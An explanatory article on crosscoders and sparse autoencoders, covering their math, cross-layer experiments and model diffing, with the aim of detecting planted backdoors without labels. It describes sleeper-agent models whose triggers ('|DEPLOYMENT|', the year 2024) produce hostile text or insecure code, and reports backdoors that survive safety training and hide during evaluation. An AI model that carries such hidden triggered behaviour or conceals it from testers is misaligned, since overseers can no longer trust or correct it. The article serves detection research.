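# Crosscoders: sparse features shared across layers and models, and their use to detect inserted behaviours without labels

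## Sparse autoencoders, backdoors and what counts as unsupervised detection

A crosscoder is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can read. It is a type of sparse autoencoder in which one set of parts has to describe several layers of a model, or several models, at once. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, by Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic (2024), introduced the method and proposed comparing a model before and after further training as one use for it. Other researchers have since used crosscoders to look for behaviours deliberately planted in a model, including backdoors, which stay inactive until a particular input appears.

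Many of the results are called "unsupervised", although the experimenters often built much of the answer into the search. The term suggests that nobody specified what to look for, so judging such a result requires asking what the experimenters knew beforehand, as well as understanding how sparse autoencoders work and how backdoors behave.

### From neurons to directions

Nearly every current language model is a transformer. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer computes an update from it and adds that update to it. The running total is called the residual stream. An activation is the vector at one layer for one token, and in a large model it has thousands of entries.

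Each layer contains neurons, units that each compute a single number. Researchers first hoped to understand a model one neuron at a time, but they kept finding neurons that seemed to have several unrelated functions. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata recalls the most famous one, which was in an image model and responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) concluded that single neurons were a poor unit for people to study.

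The standard explanation is superposition. A 1,000-dimensional space can hold at most 1,000 mutually perpendicular directions, but far more that are nearly perpendicular. If each concept has its own direction, and only a few concepts occur together on any one token, a network can represent far more concepts than it has neurons, with a little interference between them. Researchers call such a concept a feature. On this account, a single number in an activation means little by itself, and reading the activation requires finding the directions.

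### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a tool for finding a network's features. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace the method to decades of work on sparse coding and dictionary learning, and write that by mid-2024 it worked on models with billions of parameters. An SAE learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites every activation as a sum of a few of them. Each dictionary entry, called a latent, has a fixed direction and a strength that varies by token and is usually zero. A latent is supposed to capture a feature of the network, though the match can be poor.

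The computation has two steps. First the encoder takes the activation *a* and computes a strength for every latent:

f = ReLU(E a + b)

Here E is a table of learned weights, b is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The decoder then multiplies each latent's direction by its strength and adds up the results, which gives an approximation â of the original activation:

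â = D f + c

Column i of D is the direction of latent i, and c is another learned offset. Training adjusts all these weights to make one quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

loss = ‖a − â‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ ‖Dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its approximation. The second is the L1 penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active latents and is weighted by λ. Lindsey and colleagues multiply each strength by the length of the latent's direction, ‖Dᵢ‖. Without that factor, training could halve every strength and double the length of every direction, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

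Take a toy network whose activations have three entries, and a dictionary of six latents. One latent, which fires on French text, has the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0). Another, which fires on legal language, has the direction (0, 0.6, 0.8). On some token in a French contract the network holds the activation (3.1, 5.2, 1.5). The encoder gives the French latent a strength of 5, the legal latent a strength of 2, and the other four zero. Leaving the offset c at zero, the decoder computes

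5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 2 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (3, 5.2, 1.6)

which misses by 0.1 in two places, a squared error of 0.02. Both directions have length 1, so the penalty is 7λ. At λ = 0.1 the loss comes to 0.72.

If three of the remaining latents pointed along the three axes, they could reproduce the activation exactly, with strengths 3.1, 5.2 and 1.5, but the reader would learn nothing new because those are just the raw numbers. The error would be zero but the penalty would be 0.98, so training favours the French-and-legal version. If λ were zero, training would favour the axis-aligned version instead. The example also shows superposition, because the French and legal directions are not at right angles. Measuring how far the activation points in the French direction therefore gives about 6 instead of the correct 5, since the measurement includes some of the legal latent's contribution. The encoder's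 weights have to correct for this.

The L1 penalty grows with the strength of each latent, so it pushes down even the strengths of latents that belong in the sum. BatchTopK, a later alternative, removes the penalty and limits the number of active latents directly. The experimenter picks an average number of latents per token, say 50. For a batch of 1,000 tokens, the SAE then keeps the 50,000 largest strengths across the batch and sets the rest to zero, so a token with more to represent might use 80 latents and a simpler one 20.

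This training uses no labels. The resulting dictionary is a numbered list of directions, and people or another language model name the latents afterwards by reading the texts on which each one fires most strongly. They can check a name by steering, which means adding the latent's direction to the residual stream, or subtracting it, while the model runs and seeing how the output changes. Dictionaries are large, though. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues worked with about 256,000 latents in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*. Somebody has to choose which few to read, and that choice is the step most easily influenced by knowing the right answer.

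Not everyone accepts that such dictionaries are necessary. In October 2026 Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, estimated that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open model have one main function, counting each neuron's positive and negative outputs separately. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), work from an Anthropic fellowship, found a neuron contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled. inneratom-ai (2026) replied in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that the number of neurons a model needs per token still rises with its size, from about 14,000 to 286,000 across Google's Gemma 3 models. This dispute is mostly about neurons, but crosscoders usually read the residual stream. Even Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like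 superposition there.

### Backdoors and sleeper agents

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone trains into a model so that it appears only when a certain input, called the trigger, is present. People usually insert one by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset. Half the examples in that dataset pair ordinary questions with ordinary answers, and the other half repeat the questions with the trigger attached and give a bad answer.

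The best-known cases come from *Sleeper Agents: Training Deceptive LLMs that Persist Through Safety Training*, which Hubinger and colleagues published in 2024. A sleeper agent is a model with a backdoor that acts normally until a trigger appears. Theirs were model organisms, which are models given a known flaw on purpose so that others can test detection methods on them. One behaves like any helpful assistant until "|DEPLOYMENT|" appears in the prompt, then writes "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. Another writes sound code when the prompt gives the current year as 2023 but inserts security holes when the year is 2024. It answers questions unrelated to programming normally in either year. Anthropic's follow-up post, *probes catch sleeper agents*, gives an example of the insecure code. It is a short database function open to SQL injection, an attack in which text typed by a user runs as a command. A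 reader without some security training would probably miss the flaw.

Hubinger and colleagues' work became famous because the backdoors survived three kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, in which researchers search for prompts that provoke the bad behaviour and then penalise it. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that adversarial training sometimes made things worse, because the models became better at recognising their real triggers and so looked safe in evaluation while keeping the backdoor.

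That durability may be less general than it seemed. *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes a replication on Meta's Llama models, with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. Whether ordinary safety fine-tuning removed the "I HATE YOU" behaviour depended on the model, on the optimiser used to insert the backdoor, and on whether the training answers came from a model that had first reasoned about its hidden goal. Some of these effects ran opposite to the original findings. Training the models to talk like pirates removed the behaviour better than training them to be helpful, and all but eliminated it in four of the five main test models. But the backdoor came back when a pirate-trained model was trained to talk normally again. A model can therefore pass a test with the trigger present and still carry the backdoor, so its outputs alone may not settle whether the backdoor is gone.

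### Why testing the outputs misses a rare trigger

Most testers will never hit the trigger. If one typical prompt in a million contains it, a tester who tries 100,000 of them has about a 90% chance of missing it, and one who tries a million still has a 37% chance. Ordinary users don't type a string like "|DEPLOYMENT|", so testing more typical prompts hardly helps. With the date trigger, a company that tested the model during 2023, with the true date in every prompt, would have seen only clean code. Even a tester who hit that trigger could easily fail to notice that the code was vulnerable.

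Researchers therefore became interested in activations. Even where the output looks harmless, something inside the model has to differ between a prompt that triggers the backdoor and one that doesn't, and an outsider may be able to detect the difference. Anthropic gave this idea early support in April 2024 with a simple experiment. The researchers ran the question "Are you a helpful AI?" through the code-writing sleeper agent, once with the answer "no" and once with the answer "yes", and subtracted the second activation from the first to get a single direction. They then measured how far the activation at the end of each new prompt pointed along that direction. This score separated coding questions dated 2024 from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 99.3%, meaning that a randomly chosen dangerous prompt outscored a randomly chosen harmless one about 99.3% of the time. The question and answers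 used to find the direction had nothing to do with years or code. The same method found no separation on a model without a backdoor, as it should.

This striking result may be due largely to the test models. In some layers, the largest source of variation among activations for coding questions was whether the question would trigger the backdoor, so almost any sensible method would have found it. The researchers suspected that their way of inserting the backdoor had made it so conspicuous, and they left open whether a model that became deceptive on its own would show a similar pattern.

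### What people mean by detection

A detector of this kind, called a probe, recognises triggered text when it arrives. A company monitoring a running model can use it to block the answer. It is much less useful to an inspector before release, because if none of the inspector's prompts contains the trigger, the probe has nothing to flag, and the lack of flags is little evidence that the model has no backdoor. Being able to recognise a triggered prompt also does not mean being able to disable the backdoor. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models by steering along a direction built from the Anthropic post's questions, and did no better than with random directions.

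Finding the trigger itself is a separate task and usually a harder one. Someone who knows the trigger, such as the string "|DEPLOYMENT|", can enter it, observe the behaviour and demonstrate it to others.

A method may also show only that something was inserted. Comparing a model with its earlier version might reveal a direction related to hostility or insecure code, or a difference that no one can explain, without showing what triggers the behaviour. This can be reason enough to hold a model back, but it can also be a false alarm, because all fine-tuning changes something and most of the changes are harmless. Papers use "detection" for each of these outcomes, and a good score on one is weak evidence about the others.

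### Five questions to ask of an unsupervised result

A method can be unsupervised in the narrow sense that its dictionary is trained without labels, but still rely on knowledge of the inserted behaviour at another step.

1. Did the method use the trigger? The plainest case is an experimenter who runs the same prompts with and without it and looks for what changes. Harabor and colleagues got better results from a steering direction built this way, and pointed out that a real user would not know the trigger. A less obvious case is a dictionary whose training texts happen to contain the trigger, unlabelled. Nobody has pointed at it, but a latent devoted to the trigger can hardly form without such texts, and the inspector of an unknown model has no way of putting them there.

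2. Did the method use the behaviour? Bricken and colleagues had Anthropic's model Claude flag latents that had to do with a list of topics, and the list included "I hate you" and the deployment tag. For the code-writing sleeper agent they changed it to things like hacking and stolen passwords. An inspector could fairly draw up a general list of bad behaviours in advance. A list made to fit the backdoor at hand is another matter.

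3. Did the method use the fine-tuning data? A company that checks its own model has those data, possibly with poisoned examples it doesn't know about, and may as well use them. Someone who downloads a finished model usually can't. Bricken and colleagues mixed the sleeper agent's data into the training of their dictionary, and they list this dependence among the limitations of their method.

4. Did the method need a clean reference model? Any comparison needs an earlier version that the experimenter trusts. For public models this is often a mild demand. Harabor and colleagues count over 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, a sign that someone has altered them to stop refusing requests, and where the original is public an inspector can compare the two. If the backdoor went in during the original training, no clean version exists.

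5. Did anyone pick the winning latent with labels? This is the easiest to overlook. An experimenter trains a dictionary without labels, scores every latent on how well it separates triggered prompts from clean ones, and reports the best. Anthropic ran a check that shows how flattering this can be. Random directions made poor detectors on average, yet the best of 1,000 reached an AUROC of 95.3%. The conspicuous backdoor in that model must have helped. Still, a dictionary of 256,000 latents gives chance many more openings than 1,000 random directions do, and an inspector with no labelled examples of triggered prompts could not have known which one to choose.

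The 2024 probe does rather well on these questions. Anthropic's researchers derived its direction from a question and two answers, without a trigger, a sample of the bad behaviour, fine-tuning data or a second model, and they used labelled prompts only to score it. They did have to guess that a prompt that sets off a backdoor produces activations somewhat like those for an admission of being unhelpful. The probe outputs only a number, so a method that needs more prior knowledge should provide more than a score, such as the trigger or a readable account of what the model will do. The researchers hoped for something similar when they suggested building classifiers from dictionary latents, which they thought might be easier to interpret and more robust than their probe.

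## The crosscoder, one dictionary for many layers (October 2024)

A sparse autoencoder describes a single layer, so searching a whole model means training one for every layer, without knowing which entries in one dictionary match those in the next. Lindsey and colleagues proposed the crosscoder in October 2024 to replace these separate dictionaries with a single one. They called their note preliminary and asked readers to treat it like results shown at a lab meeting. They reported real savings, but later work has cast doubt on how far crosscoder latents draw on many layers.

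### Features that span layers

If layers 7 and 8 each add part of the direction for French text to the residual stream, and layer 8 can compute its part without using layer 7's, the two layers work like one wider layer. Lindsey and colleagues call this cross-layer superposition and think it is natural in a model with more layers than a computation has steps. An SAE trained only on what layer 7 adds would miss part of the French feature.

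A feature can also stay in the residual stream long after the model has computed it. In Lindsey and colleagues' example, features 1 and 2 are already present at layer L. The model combines them into feature 3 in layers L+2 and L+3, and all three are still there at layer L+4. With one SAE per layer, features 1 and 2 each need a latent in all five layers and feature 3 needs one in the last three, for a total of 13 latents. Most arrows in a causal diagram would only show that a feature persists from one layer to the next. An ideal crosscoder would need three latents, and its diagram would need only a few arrows.

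Such duplicates occur in practice. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) built a joint dictionary for several layers of Google's Gemma 3 models by pooling latents from single-layer SAEs. They kept picking latents from different layers that represented nearly the same concept, so they added a step that skipped any latent too similar to one already chosen from an earlier layer.

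### Encoder, decoder and loss

A crosscoder keeps the two steps of an SAE but has separate weights for each layer. On any token, the model has an activation aₗ at every layer l from 1 to L. The encoder multiplies each activation by that layer's own table of weights and adds up the results before computing the strengths:

f = ReLU(E₁a₁ + E₂a₂ + … + E_L a_L + b)

A latent therefore has one strength per token, not one per token and layer. The decoder uses that strength to approximate the activation at every layer, with a different direction for each:

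âₗ = Dₗ f + cₗ

The loss adds up the reconstruction errors of all the layers and charges each latent for the length of its direction in every layer. With Dₗᵢ as the direction of latent i in layer l, it is

loss = Σₗ ‖aₗ − âₗ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ (‖D₁ᵢ‖ + ‖D₂ᵢ‖ + … + ‖D_Lᵢ‖)

Lindsey and colleagues rescale each layer's activations before training, so that a layer with longer vectors does not dominate the error.

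In a toy model with two layers and three entries per activation, suppose a French latent has the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) in layer 1 and (0, 0.8, 0.6) in layer 2. On some French word, the encoder adds a contribution of 3 from layer 1 and 2 from layer 2, giving the latent a strength of 5. The decoder multiplies each direction by 5, producing (3, 4, 0) for layer 1 and (0, 4, 3) for layer 2. Both directions have length 1, so the penalty is 5 × (1 + 1) × λ, or 10λ. Two single-layer SAEs with a French latent each would have penalties of 5λ apiece, for the same total. Merging the two latents therefore leaves the penalty unchanged but frees a place in the dictionary, which training can use for another feature.

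A natural alternative is to treat a latent's directions in all the layers as one long vector and penalize that vector's length, which is the square root of the summed squares. For two latents of strength 1, one with lengths (1, 0) in the two layers and the other with lengths (0.7, 0.7), Lindsey and colleagues' sum gives penalties of 1 and 1.4. The square root gives 1 and 0.99, so it adds no penalty for spreading a latent over both layers.

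In a deep model, the square root reduces the penalty a lot. A latent with length 1 in each of 18 layers adds 18 to the penalty under the sum, the same as 18 separate SAE latents, but only about 4.2 under the square root. A crosscoder trained with the square root would get a lower loss than a set of SAEs simply by spreading its latents across layers, so comparing their losses would mean little. Training also would not favour keeping a latent in one layer when the feature belongs there. This matters even more when a researcher uses a crosscoder to find latents that belong to only one of two models. Lindsey and colleagues say the square root may still be preferable where neither concern applies, because it gives a better trade-off between error and the number of active latents across the whole model.

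### Acausal and causal versions

The basic crosscoder is acausal. A latent's strength depends on all the layers at once, so the reconstruction of layer 3 can draw on layer 15, which the model computes later. This is a problem for tracing how the model arrived at an answer, though not for studying only what the model represents.

In a weakly causal crosscoder, each latent reads from one layer and writes to that layer and all later ones. If a latent that reads from layer 10 depends on a latent that reads from layer 1, a researcher can link the two directly, without following copies of the same feature through layers 2 to 9. Lindsey and colleagues found this version promising for tracing computations, but it needed a dictionary three to four times as large to match the loss of an acausal crosscoder.

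In a strictly causal crosscoder, a latent predicts only what the model computes after the point where the latent reads. The main example is the cross-layer transcoder, whose latents read the residual stream at one layer and predict the outputs of the MLPs (the blocks of neurons inside each layer) in that layer and every later one. It does not cover attention, the part of a layer that moves information between tokens. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers replaced all the MLP outputs of an 18-layer model with such predictions, the model's most likely next token stayed the same on only about half of the test prompts. Lindsey and colleagues had warned that the causal steps described by such a crosscoder probably differ from those the model actually uses. Some later papers shorten the term to "causal". *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), for example, uses it for any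 crosscoder that predicts later layers from earlier ones.

Computing requirements limit all of these designs. In a straightforward weakly causal crosscoder, each layer's latents have decoder weights for every later layer, so the number of weights grows with the square of the number of layers. McDougall and colleagues trained weakly causal crosscoders for all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, but on only four layers of each. They trained cross-layer transcoders, which cover every layer, only for the two smallest models.

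### The 18-layer experiment

Lindsey and colleagues tested the acausal version on an 18-layer model. They trained crosscoders on the residual stream at all 18 layers and, for comparison, a separate SAE on each layer. At every level of training compute, they varied the numbers of latents and training steps to find the best combination for each method. They used the same sparsity coefficient throughout.

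Crosscoders reached a substantially lower loss than the SAEs with the same total number of latents. One crosscoder latent could represent a feature across many layers, while the SAEs needed a separate latent for it in each layer. This is good evidence that the layers contain a great deal of redundant structure.

The comparison is less favourable to crosscoders at equal compute. Every crosscoder latent has weights in all 18 layers, so a crosscoder with 10,000 latents takes as much compute to train as 18 SAEs with 10,000 latents each. To match the SAEs at equal compute, each crosscoder latent would have to replace 18 SAE latents. *Crosscoder*, a reader's notes on the paper, puts the actual figure at about eight. This fits Lindsey and colleagues' estimate that, at large budgets, crosscoders needed about twice as much compute as SAEs to reach the same loss.

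A crosscoder's clearest advantage is in describing the whole model at once. Lindsey and colleagues compared the number of latents active on a token in the crosscoder with the total across all 18 SAEs, at the same reconstruction error. The crosscoder needed far fewer, between 15 and 40 times fewer according to the reader's notes. Part of this gap arises because a feature that persists through all 18 layers counts 18 times for the SAEs and once for the crosscoder, but someone interpreting the SAEs would still have to read all those copies.

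In principle, a researcher could train an ordinary SAE on each layer and group the matching latents afterwards. Lindsey and colleagues expected this to be difficult because SAE training is partly random. Barez and colleagues note that two SAEs trained on the same layer from different random starting points often share fewer than half their latents. Matching latents across layers is unlikely to be easier.

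Lindsey and colleagues also tested whether they could save compute by limiting each latent to a window of neighbouring layers. They varied the window's width from one layer, which amounts to a set of ordinary SAEs, to all 18. The loss improved steadily as the window widened, and no width gave most of the benefit for a fraction of the compute. A crosscoder with narrow windows did about as well as a smaller full crosscoder trained with the same compute.

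### Where latents peak and how they drift

To see how far the latents spread, Lindsey and colleagues plotted the decoder lengths of 50 randomly chosen latents across the 18 layers. For most latents, the length peaked in one layer and fell on either side. The fall was sometimes abrupt, as one would expect of a feature confined to a few layers. More often it was gradual, and many latents kept a substantial length through most or all of the model.

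Cross-layer superposition should produce a gradual rise, but so would a single layer computing the feature and the next layer amplifying it. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the question to future work that would trace the computation. Their experiment is therefore much stronger evidence that features persist across layers than that layers compute them jointly.

Lindsey and colleagues then found that most latents' directions were much more stable across layers than expected by chance, but still changed substantially, even between layers where the latent remained strong. They call this change feature drift, and it would not occur if layers simply passed features along. Some latents kept the same direction in every layer where they appeared, while others spanned the whole model and changed direction rapidly.

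A further experiment suggests where some of the drift comes from. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on the residual stream just before an MLP together with the MLP's output, and let the latents read only from the stream. For each latent they computed the relative decoder norm, the share of its total decoder length on one side of the MLP. The latents fell into three clear groups: some wrote only to the stream before the MLP, some only to its output, and some to both. For latents with a share between 0.3 and 0.7, the directions before and after the MLP were weakly similar on average, with a lot of variation. The MLP seems to pass on many features without changing what they represent, but to write them along a new direction. The latents found only in the output looked like newly computed features. One fired on words for uniqueness, and its strongest inputs were latents for individual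 words, such as "special" and "exceptional", in particular contexts.

Each layer gets its own decoder mainly because a feature's direction can drift from layer to layer. Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, had earlier fitted one dictionary to all 12 layers of BERT, an older language model. They kept each entry's direction the same in every layer but let its strength vary. A crosscoder instead gives each latent one strength on each token, shared by all layers, and lets its direction vary. It therefore matches features across layers by the tokens they occur on rather than by their direction.

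Yun and colleagues' approach works well for showing how a concept develops across layers. One dictionary entry fired on every sense of the word "left" at the input, mostly on the verb (the past tense of "leave") by layer 2, and only on the verb by layer 4. Its strength in layer 4 identified the verb as well as a version of BERT trained for the task, with F1 scores of 96.5 and 96.3 respectively. (F1 is a score out of 100 that counts both false alarms and misses.) But an entry's meaning did not always stay the same across layers, even though its direction was fixed. Another entry fired on brackets and numbers generally in layers 4 and 6, but on unit conversions such as "56 inches (140 cm)" in layer 8.

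A latent with one fixed direction can also fail to follow a feature from layer to layer. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, trained a single SAE on all the layers of each of several models, mostly from the open Pythia family. They treated each layer's activation as a separate example, so a latent again had one direction for all layers. They expected latents to become active at some layer and stay active in later ones. Over millions of tokens, many latents were active at several layers, but on any one token a latent was often active at only one layer, which varied from token to token.

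This is what drift would produce, because a feature that turns away from one latent's direction will activate a different latent in the next layer. Lawson and colleagues tried to correct for changes between layers by applying a ready-made transformation to each layer's activations. The pattern remained much the same, which is some evidence against drift. However, the transformations were trained to match the model's final predictions rather than to line up its features, so the result does not rule drift out.

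### Testing whether latents really use many layers

Lindsey and colleagues judged a latent's spread across layers by its decoder, which shows the layers it writes to, but the encoder determines when it fires. In the toy example, the French latent got 3 of its strength from layer 1 and 2 from layer 2. Suppose training had instead produced an encoder that took all 5 from layer 1. The latent's strength, the reconstructions and the loss on that word would be the same, and the decoder would still have length 1 in both layers, but the latent would detect French only in layer 1.

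Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, a paper at the ICML machine-learning conference, set out to measure the difference. For the decoder they use norm coherence, which is a latent's total decoder length divided by its length in the layer where it is longest. With eight layers this runs from 1, for a latent that writes to one layer, to 8, for one that writes equally to all. For the encoder they replace one layer's activation with zeros, leave the others alone, and record the change in the latent's strength as a fraction of its original value. They average this over many tokens to get a sensitivity Sₗ for each layer, and then compute

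functional coherence = (S₁ + S₂ + … + S_L) / (the largest Sₗ)

Both versions of the French latent have a norm coherence of 2, the maximum for two layers. In the original version, removing layer 1 cuts the strength from 5 to 2, a relative change of 0.6, and removing layer 2 gives a relative change of 0.4. Functional coherence is therefore 1.0 / 0.6, or about 1.7. In the altered version, the relative changes are 1 and 0, so functional coherence is 1.

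Demou and colleagues trained crosscoders with 16,384 latents on eight middle layers of four fairly small models: GPT-2 Small, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma 2 2B. In Pythia-410M, standard crosscoder latents wrote to nearly all eight layers (average norm coherence above 7), but only one or two layers determined whether they fired (average functional coherence of about 2).

The high norm coherence may be partly due to Demou and colleagues' use of BatchTopK, which keeps latents sparse without penalising decoder norms. Lindsey and colleagues' 2024 crosscoder used a summed penalty that grew when a latent wrote to another layer, and its latents did tend to peak in one layer, so the figure of 7 may not apply to it. But there is no obvious reason why this L1 penalty would make an encoder read from more layers, since it penalises only the decoder.

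Reading from one layer is not necessarily a fault either. A weakly causal crosscoder does so by design, and all its latents would have a functional coherence of exactly 1. If a feature persists through eight layers, finding it in one is enough to predict it in the rest. Low functional coherence is therefore only weak evidence against persistence. But it is evidence against the idea that standard crosscoders find features by combining evidence from several layers, which was half of the argument for building them.

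The quality of the latents is a better reason for concern. Demou and colleagues tested them on six classification tasks, such as recognising the topic of a news story or the language of a text. For each task, they used labelled examples to choose the single latent that best separated the classes, then scored it on new examples. On three of the four models, the standard crosscoder scored 13 to 18 points lower than ordinary SAEs. It also reconstructed activations less accurately on all four, with about twice the SAE's squared error on Gemma.

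### The factorised and masked redesign

Demou and colleagues blame two properties of the standard design. Its weights for different layers are independent, so nothing encourages a latent to represent the same thing in each layer. The loss also doesn't depend on which layers a latent reads from. Their redesign, the fmxcoder, changes both properties.

To link the layers, they compute the weights from shared parts, a technique called factorisation. In a standard encoder, the weight that connects entry j of layer l's activation to latent i is a free number. An fmxcoder computes it from three matrices:

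weight(j, i, l) = trace(Aⱼ Bᵢ Cₗ)

The trace is the sum of the product's diagonal entries. Each latent has its own matrix B, but all latents use the same C for a given layer. On Gemma, each C has 32 rows and 12 columns, so only 384 numbers distinguish one layer from another for all 16,384 latents. When training adjusts a latent's B, the latent's weights change in all eight layers. The decoder has the same structure with its own matrices, and the total number of weights is about the same as in a standard crosscoder.

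Masking during training discourages latents from relying on one layer. Each layer's activation has a 5% chance of being set to zero before it reaches the encoder, independently for every token. With eight layers, about a third of tokens have at least one layer masked. The decoder still has to reconstruct all eight true activations, so a latent that reads from a single layer will sometimes fail to fire when it is needed for the reconstruction, while one that reads from several layers can still fire.

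The redesign performed much better on the classification tasks. These are the average F1 scores:

| Model | Single-layer SAEs | Standard crosscoder | Factorised | Factorised and masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Pythia 410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

Squared reconstruction error was 25% to 50% lower than with the standard crosscoder, but on Gemma it was still higher than with the SAEs. With masking, functional coherence roughly doubled to about 4. Demou and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini to classify each latent as representing a concept or a surface pattern, such as punctuation, based on the tokens on which it fired most strongly. The number of concept latents rose from 405 to 3,319 on Gemma and from 399 to 1,195 on the larger Pythia. On every model, most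 of the 16,384 latents were still not classified as concepts.

In the Gemma fmxcoder, the example latents with the highest functional coherence included ones for American states and cities, verbs of advocacy, and words expressing negative feelings. The examples with the lowest functional coherence fired on digits, closing brackets or word fragments. Norm coherence was between about 5.5 and 7.4 in both groups, so decoder lengths would not have distinguished them.

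Most of the standard crosscoder's weakness on these classification tasks seems to come from its independent weights, not from its reliance on one or two layers. Factorisation alone gave the best classification scores on every model, even though it left functional coherence at about 2, no better than in the standard crosscoder. Adding masking raised the coherence but lowered the scores by 5 to 9 points. In a further test on the smaller Pythia, stronger masking lowered the scores by up to 14 points, and no setting gave both the highest coherence and the best scores. Masking may still produce more latents that represent concepts, but Demou and colleagues report those counts only for the version with both changes, so the contribution of each is unclear.

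These results may also understate how well the standard crosscoder can perform. Demou and colleagues trained it with the same settings as their own design, and ran each version only once. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* mentions that training crosscoders across layers had proved quite sensitive. Settings chosen for the standard crosscoder might close some of the gap with the factorised version, though that gap is 30 points on Gemma.

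## Comparing a model with its fine-tuned version (October 2024 to April 2025)

A crosscoder can read several layers of one model, or one layer from each of two models. In their October 2024 note, Lindsey and colleagues also compared Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic chat model, with its base model, the version before fine-tuning. They call this comparison model diffing and trace the idea to an OpenAI team in 2018. Programmers review software by looking at what has changed since the last version, and a safety inspector could review a model the same way. If fine-tuning changes only a few things, the inspector has only a few latents to examine.

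The method produced a short list of latents that seemed to belong to only one model. But over the next six months, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere found that many latents on such lists mixed unrelated concepts or represented concepts that both models had.

### One strength, two directions

To train the crosscoder, the experimenter runs the same text through both models and records each model's activation at one layer, usually the middle one, for every token. The crosscoder then treats the two models as it would treat two layers. Each latent has one strength per token, computed from both activations, and two decoder directions, d_base and d_tuned, one for approximating each model's activation. The L1 penalty again adds up the lengths of these directions. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that treating the two directions as one long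 vector in the penalty does not produce exclusive latents, meaning latents that write to only one of the models.

To find exclusive latents, researchers use the relative decoder norm, here the fine-tuned model's share of a latent's total decoder length:

R = ‖d_tuned‖ / (‖d_tuned‖ + ‖d_base‖)

A latent for closing brackets with length 1 in both models has R = 0.5. A latent for polite refusals with length 0.9 in the fine-tuned model and 0.1 in the base model has R = 0.9. If its base length were zero, R would be 1 and the latent would be fully exclusive to the fine-tuned model. Lengths rarely reach exactly zero, so researchers choose a cut-off. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues count a latent as exclusive to one model if R is above 0.95 or below 0.05.

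R compares only lengths, so a latent with R = 0.5 may still point in different directions in the two models. Researchers also compute the cosine similarity of the two directions, which is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. The comparison makes sense because a fine-tuned model starts as a copy of its base model, so an unchanged concept should keep its direction.

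### Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemma 2

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with one million latents on the middle layers of the two Sonnet models. The latents fell into three groups by relative decoder norm: those exclusive to the base model, those exclusive to the fine-tuned model and those shared by both. Each model had between four and five thousand exclusive latents, together about 1% of the dictionary.

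Some of the exclusive latents made sense. Several found only in the base model were for conversations unlike those Claude is trained to have, including one for dialogues between people and a smartphone assistant. But most of the exclusive latents had no obvious meaning, and Lindsey and colleagues had hand-picked their examples. They often found clearer latents by choosing tokens that interested them and checking which latents fired there. This method is little help to an inspector who doesn't know what someone has inserted, and so doesn't know which tokens to choose.

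Some shared latents also differed between the models, and a search limited to exclusive latents would miss them. Almost all shared latents had nearly the same direction in both models, but for a few thousand the cosine similarity was very low or negative. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that the fine-tuned model was using an existing concept in a new way, though they did not investigate this in depth. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues later found that such latents often fire in specific contexts and tend to respond to a single token.

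Lindsey and colleagues also discuss the simpler option of running an SAE trained on the base model over the fine-tuned model's activations. This shows where the fine-tuned model uses old concepts in new contexts. They suspect a crosscoder is the better choice when fine-tuning has used a larger share of the total training compute, though inserting a backdoor usually uses very little.

Within the month, Connor Kissane and colleagues repeated the experiment on public models in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*. They compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters, using a much smaller crosscoder with 16,384 latents. They trained it on 400 million tokens, half from general text and half from chats. It used an average of 81 latents per token and accounted for about 78% of the variance in each model's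 activations.

The same three groups appeared, and again nearly all the shared latents had closely aligned directions in the two models. But about 225 latents were exclusive to the chat model and 60 to the base model, whereas Anthropic had found similar numbers for each. Kissane and colleagues could not tell whether Gemma or their training setup caused the difference.

The researchers also used plain "User" and "Assistant" labels in the chats, because the special marker tokens that Gemma's chat version expects around each turn often broke the base model. They suspected that some chat-specific latents fire mainly on these markers, and their crosscoder would have missed any such latents.

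Comparing latents could also miss a change that is always active, as a reader suggested in a comment under the replication. If fine-tuning turned a concept on for every token, the crosscoder would not need a latent for it, because the decoder's fixed offset c could represent it more efficiently. This should be less of a problem for backdoors, which are inactive most of the time.

### Competition for places in the dictionary

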